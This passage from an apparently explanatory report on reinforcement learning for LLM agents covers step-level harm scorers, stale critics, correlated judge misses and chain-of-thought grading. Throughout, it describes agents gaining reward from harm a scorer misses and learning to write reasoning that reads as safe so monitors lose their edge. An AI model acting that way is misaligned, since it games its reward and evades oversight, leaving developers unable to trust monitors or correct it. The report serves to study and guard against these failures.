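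Training on Jev's probability alone also made the models less helpful. With the helpfulness reward added, Llama's answers won 59.4% and 53.2% of comparisons with the untrained model's, and HarmBench attacks succeeded 1.7% and 3.3% of the time. Qwen's answers still lost most comparisons, and in one run its refusal rate on harmless prompts that look dangerous rose from 17.9% to 70.2%.

### What scoring every call adds

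Scoring every call in a batch of 256 episodes with 50 turns each gives the policy 12,800 scores to learn from instead of 256. If the scorer wrongly passes one call in 10,000, the error appears about once per batch, while an equally rare error in episode scores would appear about once in 39 batches. Training can reinforce an error only after the agent has encountered it, so with step scores it can start reinforcing errors sooner.

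Extra scores can also make harm easier to detect. If an episode causes harm through two unsafe calls and the scorer independently misses each with probability 0.1, it misses both only 1% of the time. But misses on similar calls in one episode are unlikely to be independent, and training favours the episodes where the scorer missed both.

Some harm comes from a series of calls that each look acceptable, as in DreamGuard's example of an internal file that ends up behind a public link. A reference judge that rates single calls may rate them all harmless, so the passed-harm rate per call can stay at zero while the episode does damage. The developer therefore also needs both rates per episode, where an episode counts as missed if its harm label is 1 and the scorer flagged none of its calls.

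These rates take many labelled episodes to measure when harm is rare. Telling a rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1% takes roughly 23,500 episodes, or 92 batches of 256, so a run of 300 updates would contain only three periods of that length.

Long episodes have already exposed gaps in testing, a separate problem from reward design. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI saw failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed, paused access, built new evaluations, and added monitoring of whole episodes.

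### Refitting the scorer on current episodes

As an agent improves, its mistakes change, and a scorer trained on old episodes falls behind. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, measured this for task success. Their method, ECHO, trains a critic that writes feedback in words. The agent attempts a task and an outside reward model scores the attempt. The critic then writes eight diagnoses, and the agent tries again with each of them. GRPO updates both the agent and the critic. If $s_o$ is the score of the first attempt and $s_r$ that of the second, the critic's reward is

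$$r_c = \ln\frac{1 - s_o + 0.1}{1 - s_r + 0.1}$$

An improvement from 0.9 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while one from 0.1 to 0.15 earns only 0.05, which gives the critic a continued incentive to find small faults in nearly perfect attempts.

Li and colleagues tested whether updating the critic matters by freezing it and changing nothing else. The table gives scores for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and DeepSearch (a search task).

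| Task | GRPO without a critic | ECHO with a frozen critic | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| ALFWorld | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| SciWorld | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| DeepSearch | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |

The frozen critic did worse than no critic on ALFWorld and SciWorld. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it did worse only on SciWorld. Li and colleagues also compared failed episodes from early, middle and late training and found that the main causes of failure had changed.

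ECHO shows that a scorer becomes outdated. This is a milder problem than an agent exploiting the scorer, because the critic's feedback was meant to help the agent succeed. Li and colleagues also warn that a bias in the reward model would reach both the agent and the critic, since both learn from it. New labels for a harm scorer would have to come from outside it.

A developer who labels only the calls about which the scorer is uncertain will never find harm that the scorer confidently passes. In Lee and colleagues' audit, people found harm in 13.3% of the responses that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, but in about 0.1% of those that both judges called safe. Reviewing disagreements is therefore a much more efficient way to find missed harm than reviewing what both judges pass, though it can't find harm that both miss.

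### Keeping the harm label in the reward

Between refits, the agent can gain reward from harmful actions that the scorer misses. Keeping the end-of-episode harm label in the reward limits this gain. When the step score is the change in predicted danger, the episode's total already includes the label. With a guard's verdicts, the total doesn't include it, so an episode in which every call passes gets no penalty even if the agent damaged the database. The developer then has to add the label as a separate penalty.

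The harm label helps only if it is reliable. In the database example, suppose running the migration on production earns a task reward of 1, stopping earns 0, the guard now passes the migration, and a harm label subtracts 1.2 from the reward. If the final check finds the damage with probability $q$, the migration earns $1 - 1.2q$ on average. Stopping earns more only if the check finds the damage more than 83% of the time.

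No published experiment appears to have tested whether keeping the label changes how much harm an agent does. The closest evidence is from mathematics, where training on *TDRM*'s learned scores alone made a model less accurate, while adding them to a check of the final answer helped slightly.

### A judge that played no part in training

The reward judge's own scores can't reveal its misses, as the regrading of SafeSearch's answers showed. A second judge may not catch them either, because judges from different developers share many errors. Of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, Jev confidently missed 30. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30 and WildGuard missed 16. Independent errors would have produced about three shared misses. In the audit of late training, people labelled ten responses harmful that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one of them.

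A second judge is therefore worth having but can't replace human review. Developers also shouldn't use it to choose checkpoints, because keeping the version of the agent it rates safest favours agents whose harm it misses.

The developer has to repeat these checks whenever the scorer changes. Rescoring 4,324 labelled items with a new version of Jev cost 14 cents and showed nearly the same weakness, with 29 confident misses instead of 30. A new version can still behave differently as a reward, so Lee and colleagues recommend measuring the passed-harm rate again in training runs that use it.

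### Scoring the reasoning or only the call

A scorer has more evidence when it reads the model's reasoning before a tool call. In the database example, the same migration command is more alarming if the model writes in its reasoning that the connection is to production and issues the command anyway. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes the same point about monitors, which can more easily catch a model that writes down its intention to cheat than one that doesn't.

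An agent can raise a reward based on its reasoning either by no longer making unsafe tool calls or by making the same calls after reasoning that reads as safe. Suppose a monitor that reads the reasoning catches 90% of unsafe calls, and one that sees only the calls catches 70%. If training removes the warning signs from the reasoning, the first monitor loses its advantage while the scores the developer watches improve.

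OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out initial guidelines for the safety documentation the company wants before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Under the guidelines, according to The Indian Express in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

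OpenAI had accidentally broken this rule before. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how graders saw the reasoning of recent OpenAI models during some of their training. The outside reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. Accidental exposure is probably a weaker test than a reward that deliberately rates the reasoning for safety at every turn.

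Developers can easily make a guard model follow the rule by removing the reasoning from its input, as in SafeSearch. If the reasoning tokens share the turn's advantage, the update still changes them, but based on the call that followed them.

The rule is harder to follow with a cost value head, which reads the whole history, including the reasoning. At $\lambda = 1$, the head is only a baseline. The blame for turn $t$ is the harm label minus $\hat V(s_t)$, which is predicted before the model writes anything in that turn, so the reasoning in turn $t$ can't lower that turn's blame through the head. At any smaller $\lambda$, $\hat V(s_{t+1})$ enters the blame for turn $t$, and reasoning that lowers this prediction also lowers the penalty. A developer who wants the local blame of a small $\lambda$ could compute the values from a copy of the history without the reasoning, which takes another pass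 through the model.

Reasoning may become less useful to monitors even if no grader reads it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI calls this control an imperfect proxy for how easy a model is to monitor, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

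For now, a separate monitor can still read the reasoning during training, as long as its alarms go to people or pause the run. If the developer also lowers the reward when the monitor raises an alarm, the agent is again being trained on how its reasoning reads.
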